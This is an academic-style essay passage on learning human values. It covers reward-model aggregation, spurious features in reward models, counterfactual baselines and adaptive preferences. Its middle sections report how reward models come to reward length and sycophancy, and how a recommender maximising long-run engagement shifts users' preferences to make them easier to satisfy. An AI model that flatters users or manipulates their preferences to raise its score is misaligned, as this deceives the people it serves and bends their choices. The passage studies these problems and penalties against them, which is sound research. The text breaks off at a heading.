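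Pooling the labels without thinking about weights is also a choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof by Siththaranjan and others that averaging over a hidden characteristic amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 laypeople rank a plain answer first, a technical one second and a technical one with references third. Another 40 people, all experts, rank the technical answer first, the one with references second and the plain one third. The plain answer gets 120 points, the technical one 140 and the one with references 40. The technical answer wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer the plain one. If the answer with references, which nobody ranks first, were removed, the plain answer would win by 60 to 40. Someone might defend the technical answer as a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. That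 is an argument about how to combine people's preferences, and a company that fits one reward model to everyone's labels is already choosing one way to combine them.

The company could avoid the choice by giving experts technical answers and laypeople plain ones. This seems right when the groups differ over what is pleasant to read, but it's less convincing if laypeople prefer the plain answer because it leaves out an alarming side effect. The company might then rely on the experts' ratings even for lay users, assuming that laypeople would agree if they knew what the experts know. This would treat laypeople's lack of knowledge as a nuisance that distorts what they want. But a patient may know about the side effect and still not want to read about it, and her low rating of the technical answer would look the same as one from a patient who didn't know.

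### Features that developers call spurious

Developers of reward models sometimes go further than adjustment by declaring a feature of an answer spurious and training the model so that its scores don't depend on it. They worry that a learned reward can predict choices well on familiar data and still fail in new situations because it relies on the wrong features. Length is the standard example. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the reward model may give points for length itself, and a language model trained on its scores will pad its answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar connect this worry with earlier research on causal confusion, including *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which Tien and others published in 2023.

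Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define the goal as counterfactual invariance. Let T be a prompt with its answer, Z the spurious feature, and T(z) the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A reward model r is invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

For length, this means that a 100-word answer would keep its score if it were 50 words long and otherwise the same. Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to write, so Wang and colleagues require only that scores be statistically independent of length, a weaker condition that their causal diagram implies. They sort the answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual training objective when the distribution of scores differs between bins.

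Wang and colleagues report that the method reduces bias from length, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), conceptual shortcuts and discrimination between demographic groups. But their diagram includes an arrow from Z to the human label, because raters do favour some answers for being long or flattering. So calling length "spurious" here means that it is no part of the true reward, even though it affects people's choices. That assumption is built into the diagram from the start. They acknowledge this in a footnote to their statement that the model can learn true causality, writing that "true represents the user's belief about what is true". The user is presumably whoever applies the method.

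The penalty can also unintentionally lower scores that were deserved. If long answers are better on average because they are more complete, making scores independent of length reduces the credit they get for completeness. Wang and colleagues also test a version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers, which is less drastic because it still allows chosen answers to be longer on average. With either version, someone must decide how much of the connection between length and preference is legitimate.

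The sycophancy test has a similar gap. Each prompt contains a question and a user who suggests an answer but says she isn't sure. The phrase "Yes, you are right" appears before the chosen response 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time. Under this test, a good reward model should ignore the phrase. The design is a clean way to check whether a method removes a planted shortcut. However, the template has the user suggest the correct answer, so the phrase is true, and an unsure person might well want to hear it. Truth is a good reason to penalise agreement with a mistaken user, but not with a user who is right.

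In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid naming the spurious features in advance, because developers can't foresee every shortcut. Their method takes a language model's numerical representation of a prompt and its answer and splits it into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal. The reward depends only on the causal part. Training optimises the causal part to predict human choices and penalises any surplus information in it. A second network tries to predict the same choices from the non-causal part, and training changes that part until the prediction fails. Another training term requires the two parts together to preserve the original information, so that the method can't succeed by discarding everything.

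Yang and colleagues report that, on mathematical problems and open-ended dialogue, their method produced more accurate reward models than earlier methods, better language models after training, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. These are useful improvements, but it's less clear that the method can separate shortcuts from good reasons for preferring a response. If raters consistently prefer flattery, then flattery predicts their choices, and the objective favors keeping it in the causal part. The penalty on surplus information may remove weak shortcuts, but it won't treat a strong one as surplus, because it helps predict what raters choose. Yang and colleagues also test the split by measuring sensitivity to length and sycophancy, so the evaluation still relies on their own list of spurious features.

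The grounds for calling a feature spurious are stronger in some cases than in others. Yang and colleagues can point out that a longer mathematical solution isn't necessarily more correct, and anyone can check the proof. If raters score answers differently depending on a person's race, the objection is that they shouldn't, even if they do it reliably. In ordinary dialogue, people may care about length itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list length among the familiar spurious features, but they also use conciseness as an example of a real influence on reward, since a summary calls for more of it than a story does. They mention a method by Liu and others that treats every feature unrelated to the prompt as spurious. That method would presumably discard the preference of a user who wants all her answers short because she reads them on a phone, since her preference doesn't depend on the prompt.

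### When a feature is part of what it seems to cause

In all these examples, we can at least imagine changing the feature and leaving the rest alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that for social categories this often makes no sense. They criticize modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others. Analysts rely on this assumption to separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the Berkeley case, analysts imagine everyone applying to the mathematics department and then compare men with women.

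Religion illustrates Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to modularity. Suppose a causal diagram has "Catholic" and Sunday Mass as separate variables, connected by an arrow. Modularity implies that if all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a temple instead of Sunday Mass, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. They think this is plainly false, because the practices and beliefs make Catholicism what it is. Pearl usually replies to doubts about modularity that a model can define an intervention even if it is physically impossible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the problem is conceptual. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule doesn't isolate the atom's effect on water, because it leaves a hydroxide ion.

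A Catholic upbringing can cause someone to be Catholic, but that is separate from what being Catholic consists of. The same distinction applies to preferences. Suppose Maria uses the career assistant and turns down every job with Sunday shifts because she goes to Mass. A designer might want to know how much she values these jobs apart from her religion. But her wish to be at Mass is part of practising her faith, and it's unclear what would be left of that wish to measure without the faith. Her upbringing is different because, on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account, it caused her faith and is not part of it. One can therefore sensibly ask what she would want if her parents had raised her differently. Whether the answer should affect the advice she gets is another question. Some preferences also refer to a person's upbringing, such as wanting to keep a promise to one's grandmother, and these are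 harder to describe if the upbringing is imagined away.

The argument carries over only partly, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write about categories, not individuals. They grant that one person's features can vary. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. An assistant mostly deals with individuals, so it can ask what Maria would do if she stopped going to Mass. But it can't assume that the rest of her preferences would mean the same to her afterwards.

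*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) shows how making people equal in one respect can make them unequal in another. Suppose researchers tell a prosecutor that two arrestees, one Black and one white, were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The files now match, but if perceiving race includes having expectations about where people spend their time, the prosecutor will find the location unremarkable for the Black arrestee and surprising for the white one. Location is then what methodologists call a bad control, because controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

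The same problem arises when the career assistant adjusts for community ties. The gap in seeking promotion between people with wide and restricted opportunities is 38 percentage points overall and 20 among people with the same ties. Using the smaller figure means assuming that having no close ties is the same condition in both groups, but matching people on ties doesn't make them alike. Most people with wide opportunities have no close ties and may never have wanted any. Only one in five people with restricted opportunities has none, and some of these may have left home after a quarrel or lost their families.

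Hu and Kohler-Hausmann separate two kinds of assumption in such studies. The first is about what people perceive when they perceive race, a question for psychology and sociology whose answers researchers can test. The second is about which similarities entitle two people to equal treatment. That question is normative, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers often answer it by deciding what to call a confounder. They object to researchers presenting value judgments as statistical method, but not to the use of value judgments in causal studies.

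### Writing the constitutive assumption into the model

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* offers a way to accept all this without giving up on causal models of social categories. It treats race as a high-level summary of more specific features, and the modeller has to write down which features make up the category and how. Once that link is explicit, the model can still include race as a cause, and critics can challenge the link on empirical or normative grounds.

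Maria's faith can illustrate the idea. Let B = 1 if a person believes the Church's teachings and M = 1 if she attends Sunday Mass. A rule τ defines faith from these features:

F = τ(B, M)

Faith (F) is defined by belief (B) and attendance (M), so an analyst can change it only by changing one or both. Suppose that people who believe and attend turn down Sunday shifts 80% of the time, people who believe but don't attend 30%, and people who do neither 10%, and that these differences are entirely causal.

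The effect of faith on refusals depends on how the modeller defines faith and which change the modeller considers. One modeller defines faith as belief together with attendance. Losing faith could then mean stopping attendance only, which lowers refusals by 50 points, or giving up both, which lowers them by 70. Another modeller defines faith as belief alone. A person can now stop attending and keep her faith, so the 50-point drop is no longer an effect of losing it. Losing faith then lowers refusals by 70 points for someone who gives up belief and attendance together, and by 20 points for someone who had already stopped attending.

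Clara could dispute the first definition, under which she has no faith. Researchers could gather some evidence on this by asking how Catholics use the word, or by finding out whether believers who stay away from Mass still organise their lives around the Church. Better evidence could also correct the three percentages. But even if everyone agreed on one definition and one set of numbers, designers could use the same model to recommend different jobs. A designer who regards Maria's faith as a nuisance would set B and M to 0, predict that she would refuse only one Sunday shift in ten, and have the assistant recommend those shifts. Another, who regards her faith as part of what she wants, would leave B and M at 1 and have the assistant recommend other jobs.

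## Which counterfactual baseline to use

The designer who imagined Maria without her faith had to say what would replace it, and chose no belief and no Mass. Questions about influence often leave out the replacement. For example, "What would this person want if she hadn't grown up with so few options?" has no answer until someone chooses a counterfactual baseline, which here is the childhood she would have had instead. Different baselines can give different answers about the same person.

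### Three baselines for one career

Suppose Lena uses the career assistant. She is one of the 500 people in the earlier table who grew up with restricted opportunities, and one of the 400 among them with close ties to a traditional local community. She isn't seeking promotion, and only 26% of the 500 are.

One baseline gives these people wide opportunities from childhood. If wide opportunities would also have loosened their community ties, the estimate for the group rises to 64%, the share among people who grew up with wide opportunities. If they would have kept their current ties, it rises only to 46%. Both figures assume that the two groups don't differ in other ways that affect ambition. Either way, this baseline changes most of Lena's life. She might still have her parents and her temperament, but she would have gone to a different school, learned a different trade and perhaps married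 someone else. She could reasonably say that the ambitions she would have had in that life are no guide to her own.

Another baseline keeps Lena's past as it was but gives her wider options today. The company would offer her group real openings, with the training and childcare they need to take them up, and see who applies. It can't predict the result from the table, because nobody in the table grew up with restricted opportunities and later got wide ones. Even the 46% figure, which holds community ties fixed, comes from people who had wide opportunities all along. The company would have to run a trial and decide how long to wait, since perhaps 30% would be seeking promotion after a month and 45% after three years.

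Restoring Lena's options leaves nearly everything about her unchanged, so if her preferences adapted to years without those options, the adaptation may persist. If she still turns promotion down, the trial won't show whether she never wanted it or gave up wanting it long ago. If she starts to want it, her new colleagues may be influencing her as much as her old town did. The main advantage of this baseline is that it describes something that could happen to the real Lena, who could then say what she thinks of it.

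A designer could also use what people elsewhere want as the baseline. Suppose that everyone in the table who grew up with wide opportunities lives in another town. Of these people, 64% are seeking promotion, the same figure as before, but the figure now describes only them and so needs no causal assumption. Using it as a baseline for Lena still assumes that their preferences are a standard for hers, and it takes no account of anything about her. If they want promotion because rents are higher where they live, their preferences are a poor guide even to what she would want with their options.

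### From an all-knowing user to random recommendations

Recommender systems raise the same problem over a shorter period, and researchers have expressed a baseline for them as a formula. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to predict, before a new recommender's release, how it would change users' preferences. They worry that a system maximising engagement over many steps will gain by making people easier to satisfy. For example, someone with a strong taste for one kind of content may be easier to engage than someone with milder tastes.

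Calling a change in a user's preferences suspicious requires an account of how those preferences would otherwise have developed. "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" does not specify which changes are good. It defines "safe shifts", which are changes trusted not to be especially harmful, and treats a large departure from these as a reason to investigate.

The ideal baseline for Carroll and colleagues is a user who knows everything and fully controls how her preferences develop. She could access and take in all the content directly, without depending on a short, biased list. No company can collect data from such a user, so the researchers substitute an ordinary user who receives random recommendations, and they call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They reason that random recommendations at least remove the recommender's own agency. They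 also describe this substitute as an approximation to having no recommender.

These three conditions are very different. An all-knowing user picks from everything, while a user with random recommendations picks from a random sample of the catalogue. If 60% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, about 60% of the videos she sees will be too, and the catalogue partly depends on what the platform has paid people to make. Without a recommender, many people would do something else, but the simulated users can't because they have to pick an item from every list. The substitution is understandable, since a company can actually show people random recommendations, but the result is weak evidence of what an all-knowing person would come to want.

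The formula for the distance between a user's preferences and the baseline is:

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user chooses at step t, u_t is her preferences at that step under the recommender, and u_t^safe is the preferences she would have had under the baseline. All three are vectors, or lists of numbers. The dot product x_t · u_t is engagement, the value of the item to someone with those preferences. For each item the user chose, the formula takes the difference between its value under the preferences she has and its value under the preferences she would have had, then adds up these differences.

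In the simulation, items and preferences are points on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Suppose a recommender has shifted a user's preferences to 270° and she chooses an item there. Under the baseline, her preferences would be at 80°. The item scores 1 by her actual preferences and about −0.98 by her baseline ones, so this step adds about 1.98 to D.

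D is not a distance in the geometrical sense. It can be zero when the two sets of preferences differ, provided the chosen items have equal value under both. It can be negative if the items have more value under the baseline preferences.

### What the penalty achieved

Nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, whose preferences are points on a circle and start near 130°. They adapted the rule for how preferences change from a model by Bernheim and others. At each step, users tend to move towards preferences that they expect future recommendations to satisfy, but they also give weight to their current ones. The simulation makes users choose more predictably around 80° and most predictably around 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with those preferences. With random recommendations, preferences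 drift mostly towards 80°. A recommender that maximises long-run engagement drives them to the other side of the circle.

The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, using a mixture of recommenders, and used them to train and check a model that predicts preferences from the lists users saw and the choices they made. For their main comparison they did without this model. They let the recommenders learn from the simulated users themselves, and calculated the scores from the true rules. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 trajectories:

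| Preferences used to score the user's choices | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those she started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training gets the most engagement, at 7.49. But the same choices score about zero when judged by users' original preferences, and below zero when judged by their natural ones. The short-sighted recommender, which optimizes only for the next step, pushes people in the same direction but less strongly.

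The penalized objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. The researchers subtracted a third of each, which gives the three scores equal weight. With this penalty, engagement falls to 5.28, while the other two scores rise to 6.21 and 4.57. The distance from the random baseline shrinks from 8.58 to 0.71. The distance from users' initial preferences becomes −0.93, which means that users would have liked the choices more with their original preferences than they do with their current ones.

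The penalised system was trained on the same three scores that appear in the table, so a high total is expected if training worked. The experiment shows that a recommender can keep users close to a chosen baseline with a moderate loss of engagement, but it gives no evidence that the baseline was the right one.

A real company would have to estimate the baseline scores with the learned model, which makes large errors. For the unpenalised long-horizon system, the model estimated a score of 2.05 on the random baseline, but the true score was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, so a company could use it to choose between the two. But a company evaluating only the unpenalised system would have thought it fairly harmless.

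Carroll and colleagues also separate two questions that resemble two of Lena's baselines: how a user's preferences would develop if she switched to a new recommender today, and how they would have developed if she had used it from the start. To answer the second, one model estimates her initial preferences from her recorded choices, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under the new recommender. Only the estimated initial preferences carry over to the imagined user, and the researchers acknowledge that losing the rest of her initial state of mind makes the answer less accurate. A designer who asked what Lena would want after a different childhood would also have to decide what to carry over. Her early preferences would be of little help, because small children don't have many preferences about careers.

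### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers acknowledge several limits to their experiment. They chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, which may not happen in some real settings. Real preferences also change because of people's beliefs about the world, whereas the simulated users only form beliefs about what the recommender will show them next. The method also has to assume how choices reflect preferences. A company could compare predicted choices with real ones, but different preferences can fit the same choices.

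The word "natural" is also somewhat questionable. The simulated users come to want what they expect to get, much as the fox came to despise the grapes. The natural baseline therefore contains something like adaptive preferences too, except that users have adapted to the catalogue instead of to a recommender.

Using people's initial preferences as a frozen baseline avoids this problem but treats every change as suspect. Carroll and colleagues, who don't want a system that actively keeps anyone the same, call it a very crude proposal because people routinely change. The frozen and natural baselines can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a user starts at 130° and would drift to 80° with random recommendations. The frozen baseline counts letting her drift as a failure, while the natural baseline counts holding her at 130° as interference. If a system holds her at 130° and she chooses items there,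 each item scores 1 by her initial preferences and 0.64 by her natural ones. If it lets her drift to 80° and she chooses items there, the scores are reversed.

The experiment's penalty uses both baselines, which the researchers describe as hedging their bets. Hedging is reasonable when nobody knows which baseline is right. But weighting the two equally is also a choice, and the results don't support equal weights over, say, three to one.

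### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* allows a system some influence and limits the amount. The limits compare the person's preferences with how they would develop under a reference policy:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Here θ_t is the person's preferences at step t, π is the system's policy, and π₀ is the reference policy that supplies the baseline. The function d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are. B is the limit for the whole period, and δ_max is the limit at each step.

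Suppose the budget B is 10, δ_max is 2 and the period has ten steps. A lasting change of 1 unit at the first step uses the whole budget, because it counts again at every step. The same change at the last step uses only a tenth. The rule is therefore much stricter about early influence, which might suit a system for adults better than one for schoolchildren.

Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how fast preferences change, but as written it limits the gap from the baseline. A system could move someone from 2 units above the baseline to 2 units below it in a single step without breaking the limit, but would break it by moving her very slowly to 3 units above. The formula also compares averages, so it could register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push a moderate voter left or right. A more careful version could fix these problems, and Kanwal and Tran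 offer only a sketch, without experiments.

Even if the formula were fixed, we would still have to choose the baseline π₀. Kanwal and Tran say that the appropriate baseline depends on culture and a person's stage of development. Minimal intervention may suit some cases, while in education they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics is 3 out of 10, and would stay at 3 if everyone left her alone but rise to 6 with a human tutor. An AI tutor that raises it to 6 has a gap of 3 from minimal intervention and no gap from the human tutor. An AI tutor that leaves it at 3 has no gap from minimal intervention but a gap of 3 from the human tutor, so under the tutor baseline it counts as influencing her even though it has no effect on her.

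The remark about context is sensible, but people will disagree about what the context requires, and human tutors differ in what they encourage. In a town where families expect girls to leave school at fourteen, encouraging a girl to stay could count as excessive influence under a baseline that follows local culture. On a related problem, Kanwal and Tran write that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction, and that preserving someone's agency may then require intervention. To use this exception, a designer has to decide which preferences encode harm, and the baseline was supposed to help with that kind of decision.

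### The slave owner's proposal

Philosophers have argued about baselines for more than fifty years in their work on coercion, and their arguments help test whether a baseline can be free of moral content. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped the modern debate. Many philosophers hold that threats coerce people and offers don't. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both have the same form: someone proposes to bring about a consequence if and only if another person does a certain thing. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it could be an offer from a drug company. A threat, unlike an offer, would make the person worse off than some baseline.

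Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected" course of events. This can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener's *Coercion* describes these as a statistical baseline and a moral one. Both baselines give the same result for the robber, because people usually can, and should be able to, keep their money without getting shot.

The statistical and moral baselines give different results for Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer on the statistical baseline, since the slave would otherwise get his usual beating, but a threat on the moral baseline, since nobody should beat him at all.

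An assistant that measured its influence against what usually happens would make the same mistake. If Lena's employer never promotes people from her town, encouraging her to apply would count as a large influence, and steering her towards the usual jobs would count as no influence.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one on which nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat. This works less well for value learning, because the designers are still trying to find out what Lena prefers. If restricted opportunities shaped what she wants, they may also have shaped which baseline she would pick. Michael Gorr proposed relying on the recipient's preferences in every case, and the encyclopedia's objection is that people can prefer almost anything. Most customers would prefer free electricity, but a power company doesn't coerce them by threatening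 to cut them off if they don't pay.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) openly uses a moral baseline. He counts a proposal as a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. A similar baseline for Lena would be the opportunities she was entitled to. That would explain why a discriminatory employer's effect on her ambitions is suspect, while the effect of losing a fair competition for a job may not be. But the designers would have to decide what opportunities society owes people before they could infer what anyone wants.

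David Zimmerman tried to avoid moral judgments by asking what would happen without interference from the person making the offer. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander work for barely enough to live on. The offer improves her situation. But if the employer has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the offer with what she could get by leaving the island, and counts it as coercive if she would prefer that. This is much like restoring Lena's options, except that Zimmerman restores only those the employer took away. If a storm had destroyed the boats, he might call the offer exploitative but not coercive. Lena's options may have been narrowed by an employer, a recession or geography, and a designer who restores them has to decide whether the cause matters.

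A baseline can be free of moral content in the sense that researchers can establish it without settling any moral question. They can find out, for example, how often the owner beats the slave, or what the islander could earn on the mainland. This lets people describe an influence before they judge it. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Under a non-moral account, we can call this coercion and leave open whether the officer was right. Similarly, researchers using a neutral measure can count a good teacher's effect on a pupil as influence without calling it a distortion.

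However, Kiener notes that defenders of non-moral accounts often admit they can't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent, and that explaining this may require a value judgment. Value learning has the same gap. A statistical baseline can show that an influence changed what Lena wants, but a designer needs a further reason to give her changed preference less authority.

### Is "no AI system" a neutral baseline?

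A designer could reply that the assistant should leave people's preferences as they would have been without it. The inaction policy in the example of Bob and the conspiracy content is one version of this idea. The idea has merit because the company, which didn't cause Lena's upbringing, does cause whatever its product changes, and it can measure those changes by withholding the product from a random group of people. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study of this kind, in which researchers removed some people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. Their news consumption and political polarisation fell, and their reported well-being rose.

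But "no system" doesn't fully specify the alternative. Without the career assistant, Lena might ask an adviser at the job centre, her father or a rival company's assistant. Without its recommender, a video platform would still have to show videos in some order, such as newest or most popular first. Each alternative could lead to different preferences. In the Facebook study, some people lost access while others kept theirs, so the result doesn't show what the people who lost access would have been like in a world without Facebook.

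The designer also has to decide what else to remove from the baseline besides the software. Suppose Lena's employer provides the assistant and also refuses to promote people from her town. If we remove only the assistant, its influence looks small, because it recommends the jobs she would have ended up in anyway. If we also remove the refusal, as Zimmerman does with the ban on boats, the employer's influence looks much larger.

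According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. A company that wants to know whether its assistant manipulates people has good reason to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. That comparison helps much less in finding out what Lena values, because it doesn't remove the effects of what happened to her before she opened the app. An assistant could have no influence on her by this measure and still mistake her low expectations for contentment.

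## Which influences count as distortion

Lena's reluctance to seek promotion has many causes, which might include her mother's caution, a teacher's low opinion of her, twenty years in a town with one large employer, and her fondness for Sunday lunch with her cousins. Every preference has causes, so having them can't discredit a preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that presumably none of our preferences are fully self-created, and yet some are autonomous. A system that removes distorting influences before it treats a preference as authoritative therefore needs a test for which influences distort.

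Some apparent distortions involve no change of preference. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, and least of all a lawyer. When she finds out that she lacks the talent for music, she studies philosophy instead. She always preferred philosophy to law, so that preference has not adapted. Her preferences would have adapted if she had come to believe that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music.

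The same goes for Lena. If she turns down promotions because they involve night shifts and a hostile manager, she is choosing the best of her poor options. Her preference has adapted only if she no longer wants even a good promotion on fair terms. Job applications rarely reveal the difference, because they record only choices among existing jobs. Confusing the two can do harm. Enoch says that taking away a person's best available option, without changing whatever made the alternatives worse, adds insult to injury.

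### Influences that work unnoticed

Elster's test, from his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), concerns how people react when options are unavailable to them. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) examines it closely. In one reaction, a person believes she can't have something and stops wanting it without noticing why. Elster says this happens "behind the back" of the person and that a drive shapes her preference. In another reaction, which he calls character planning, she knows her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. Elster thinks character planning is good for autonomy, or at least not bad in the same way.

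For Lena, the route that Elster's test marks as distorting would be:

few openings → belief that promotion is out of reach → unnoticed drive → no wish for promotion

The test does not count the other ways that having few openings could have changed Lena's preferences as distortion. Having few openings might have led her to watch her town's only manager at work and conclude that she would hate his job. Or she might have decided at thirty to stop minding, which would be character planning.

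Colburn thinks Elster has noticed something important but hasn't explained what is wrong with it. The fault can't be that the process is unconscious, since hunger and tiredness also give us preferences we never consciously formed. A higher-order preference, meaning a preference about what to prefer, doesn't guarantee autonomy either. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she were more obedient. Her upbringing may well have given her that wish, and her reluctance to wash the dishes may be the more autonomous preference.

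Colburn's own test is whether an influence is covert, meaning that it explains the person's preference only as long as she is unaware of it. He takes an example from Roger Crisp: a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience start to want some. They suppose they want it because ice cream is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they may disown the craving or find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, but the frames alone no longer explain what they want. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them.

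This test counts an influence as distortion if it would stop working once the person knew about it. That includes some advertising and some effects of restricted options. A covert influence could make Lena ambitious as easily as content. An influence doesn't count just because she hasn't noticed it. She may never have thought about how much her grandmother's advice affected her, and hearing about it might change nothing.

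A company could try the test by telling people how their upbringing may have affected their ambitions and then asking again what they want, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Someone who still doesn't want promotion may have had good reasons all along or may have only just found some. On Colburn's account, the original preference was free of covert influence only in the first case. An app also influences people when it tells them their contentment is a symptom of their upbringing.

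Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn's argument fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Colburn later gave the test even more weight in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), where he proposes that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation, and that only satisfying authentic preferences contributes to a life going well. This seems too strong when applied to how a preference began. A woman who took up the harp because of a subliminal advertisement, and has loved playing it for forty years, surely gains something from playing. Colburn could answer that the advertisement stopped explaining her preference long ago, but then a designer has to find out what sustains a preference today as well as what started it.

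### Harmful preferences and unjust histories

Severe oppression is a difficult case for tests based only on the person's state of mind. Enoch discusses a young woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She identifies completely with this preference and doesn't want to be rid of it. She might also know that custom taught it to her, so the influence need not be covert. Enoch finds it implausible to call her fully autonomous just because no part of her objects to the preference. He also doubts that Elster's original idea was meant for such cases.

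Khader's 2011 test starts with what a preference is for. The mental mechanism that produced it doesn't matter. Any route from bad conditions to a preference counts as distortion, whether open or hidden, but only if the preference conflicts with the person's basic flourishing. The test flags the hungry woman's preference. It doesn't flag Lena's if her present job pays the rent and leaves her evenings free, even if she became content with it purely through sour grapes.

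Enoch gives two counterexamples to tests based only on a preference's content. In the first, somebody uses unjust means to change another person's bad preference into a good one. The new preference still seems less than autonomous, though its content is fine. In the second, a woman gives up food for her husband out of love, in a society where nobody expects it of her, and Enoch sees no failure of autonomy. Khader's test gives the same result for the wife because it also covers the conditions in which the preference formed. But it does not catch the preference improved by unjust means. Khader may not see this as a flaw, since she warns against treating adaptation as a lack of autonomy.

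On Enoch's own test, a preference is nonautonomous if it was "shaped (in the appropriate way) under the causal influence of unjust conditions", where the injustice violates the person's own rights or entitlements. The fox's preference is not nonautonomous on this test, because nobody wronged him by growing the vine too high. If Aesop had taken away grapes that belonged to the fox, and the fox had then stopped wanting them, his new preference would have been nonautonomous. Whether an influence counts as distortion on this test therefore depends more on where it starts than on the psychological process that follows.

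Enoch doesn't offer this as a complete account of autonomy, and he accepts that other things, such as false beliefs, can also undermine a preference. He considers using a morally neutral list of suspect influences instead, such as coercion and manipulation. But he doubts that anyone can define these without moral terms, and he wants an explanation of why each one belongs on the list.

The words "in the appropriate way" limit which preferences Enoch's test discredits. Without some such limit, the test would discredit a refugee's love for the husband she met in the camp, since she would never have met him if soldiers hadn't driven her from her home. A designer who adopts the test has to decide how closely a preference must be connected to the wrong for the test to discredit it.

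Enoch also distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Nonalienation means that a person's own deep commitments settle how she lives, and sovereignty means that she has the last word. If injustice helped shape a preference, that counts against it as an expression of nonalienation. It doesn't affect her sovereignty, which other people may violate if they take the preference less seriously because it is adaptive. An assistant could therefore have good reason to doubt that Lena's reluctance is fully her own and still be obliged to leave the decision to her.

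### When the test presupposes a worse life

Elizabeth Barnes objected to this whole approach in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say they are content to be disabled, and some say they wouldn't choose otherwise. Other people sometimes dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes argues that the dismissal assumes being disabled is worse than not being disabled, which is the point in dispute. People come to like many kinds of circumstances they didn't choose, and observers tend to become suspicious only when they already think the circumstances are bad.

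Colburn says of the fox who calls the grapes sour that "we know better". An observer can check by tasting a grape. Suppose a woman deaf from birth says she has no wish to hear, and mentions her language, friends and work. An observer who attributes her answer to an unnoticed drive needs evidence of that drive, and his conviction that hearing is better isn't evidence of it. Elster's and Colburn's tests don't rank lives, but someone applying them can easily do so.

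The objection is most serious for Khader's test, because someone must first say what basic flourishing includes. If the list includes hearing, the deaf woman's case is decided before anyone has asked her about it, whereas a shorter list of food, safety and some company leaves it open. Enoch's test doesn't require ranking lives, but it does require a view of what society owes deaf people. It can also work in either direction. If a society treats deaf people unjustly and some of them come to wish they could hear, the test may discredit that wish.

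Being content with a condition is also different from preferring it. Enoch cites research, via the philosopher Peter Railton, on people with colostomy bags. Those with a permanent bag report more well-being than they had expected, and more than patients with a temporary one, but they would still rather live without it. They have grown used to the bag without changing their preference. A system would be wrong to treat their well-being as proof that they prefer the bag, or to dismiss it as self-deception.

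Barnes's objection applies to the career assistant too. Its designers have asked what lowered the ambitions of people with restricted opportunities, but not what raised everyone else's, although rivalry between colleagues or years of advertising could have done so. If they look for distortion only among people who don't want promotion, they are assuming that wanting it is the healthy condition.

### Removing an influence along some routes only

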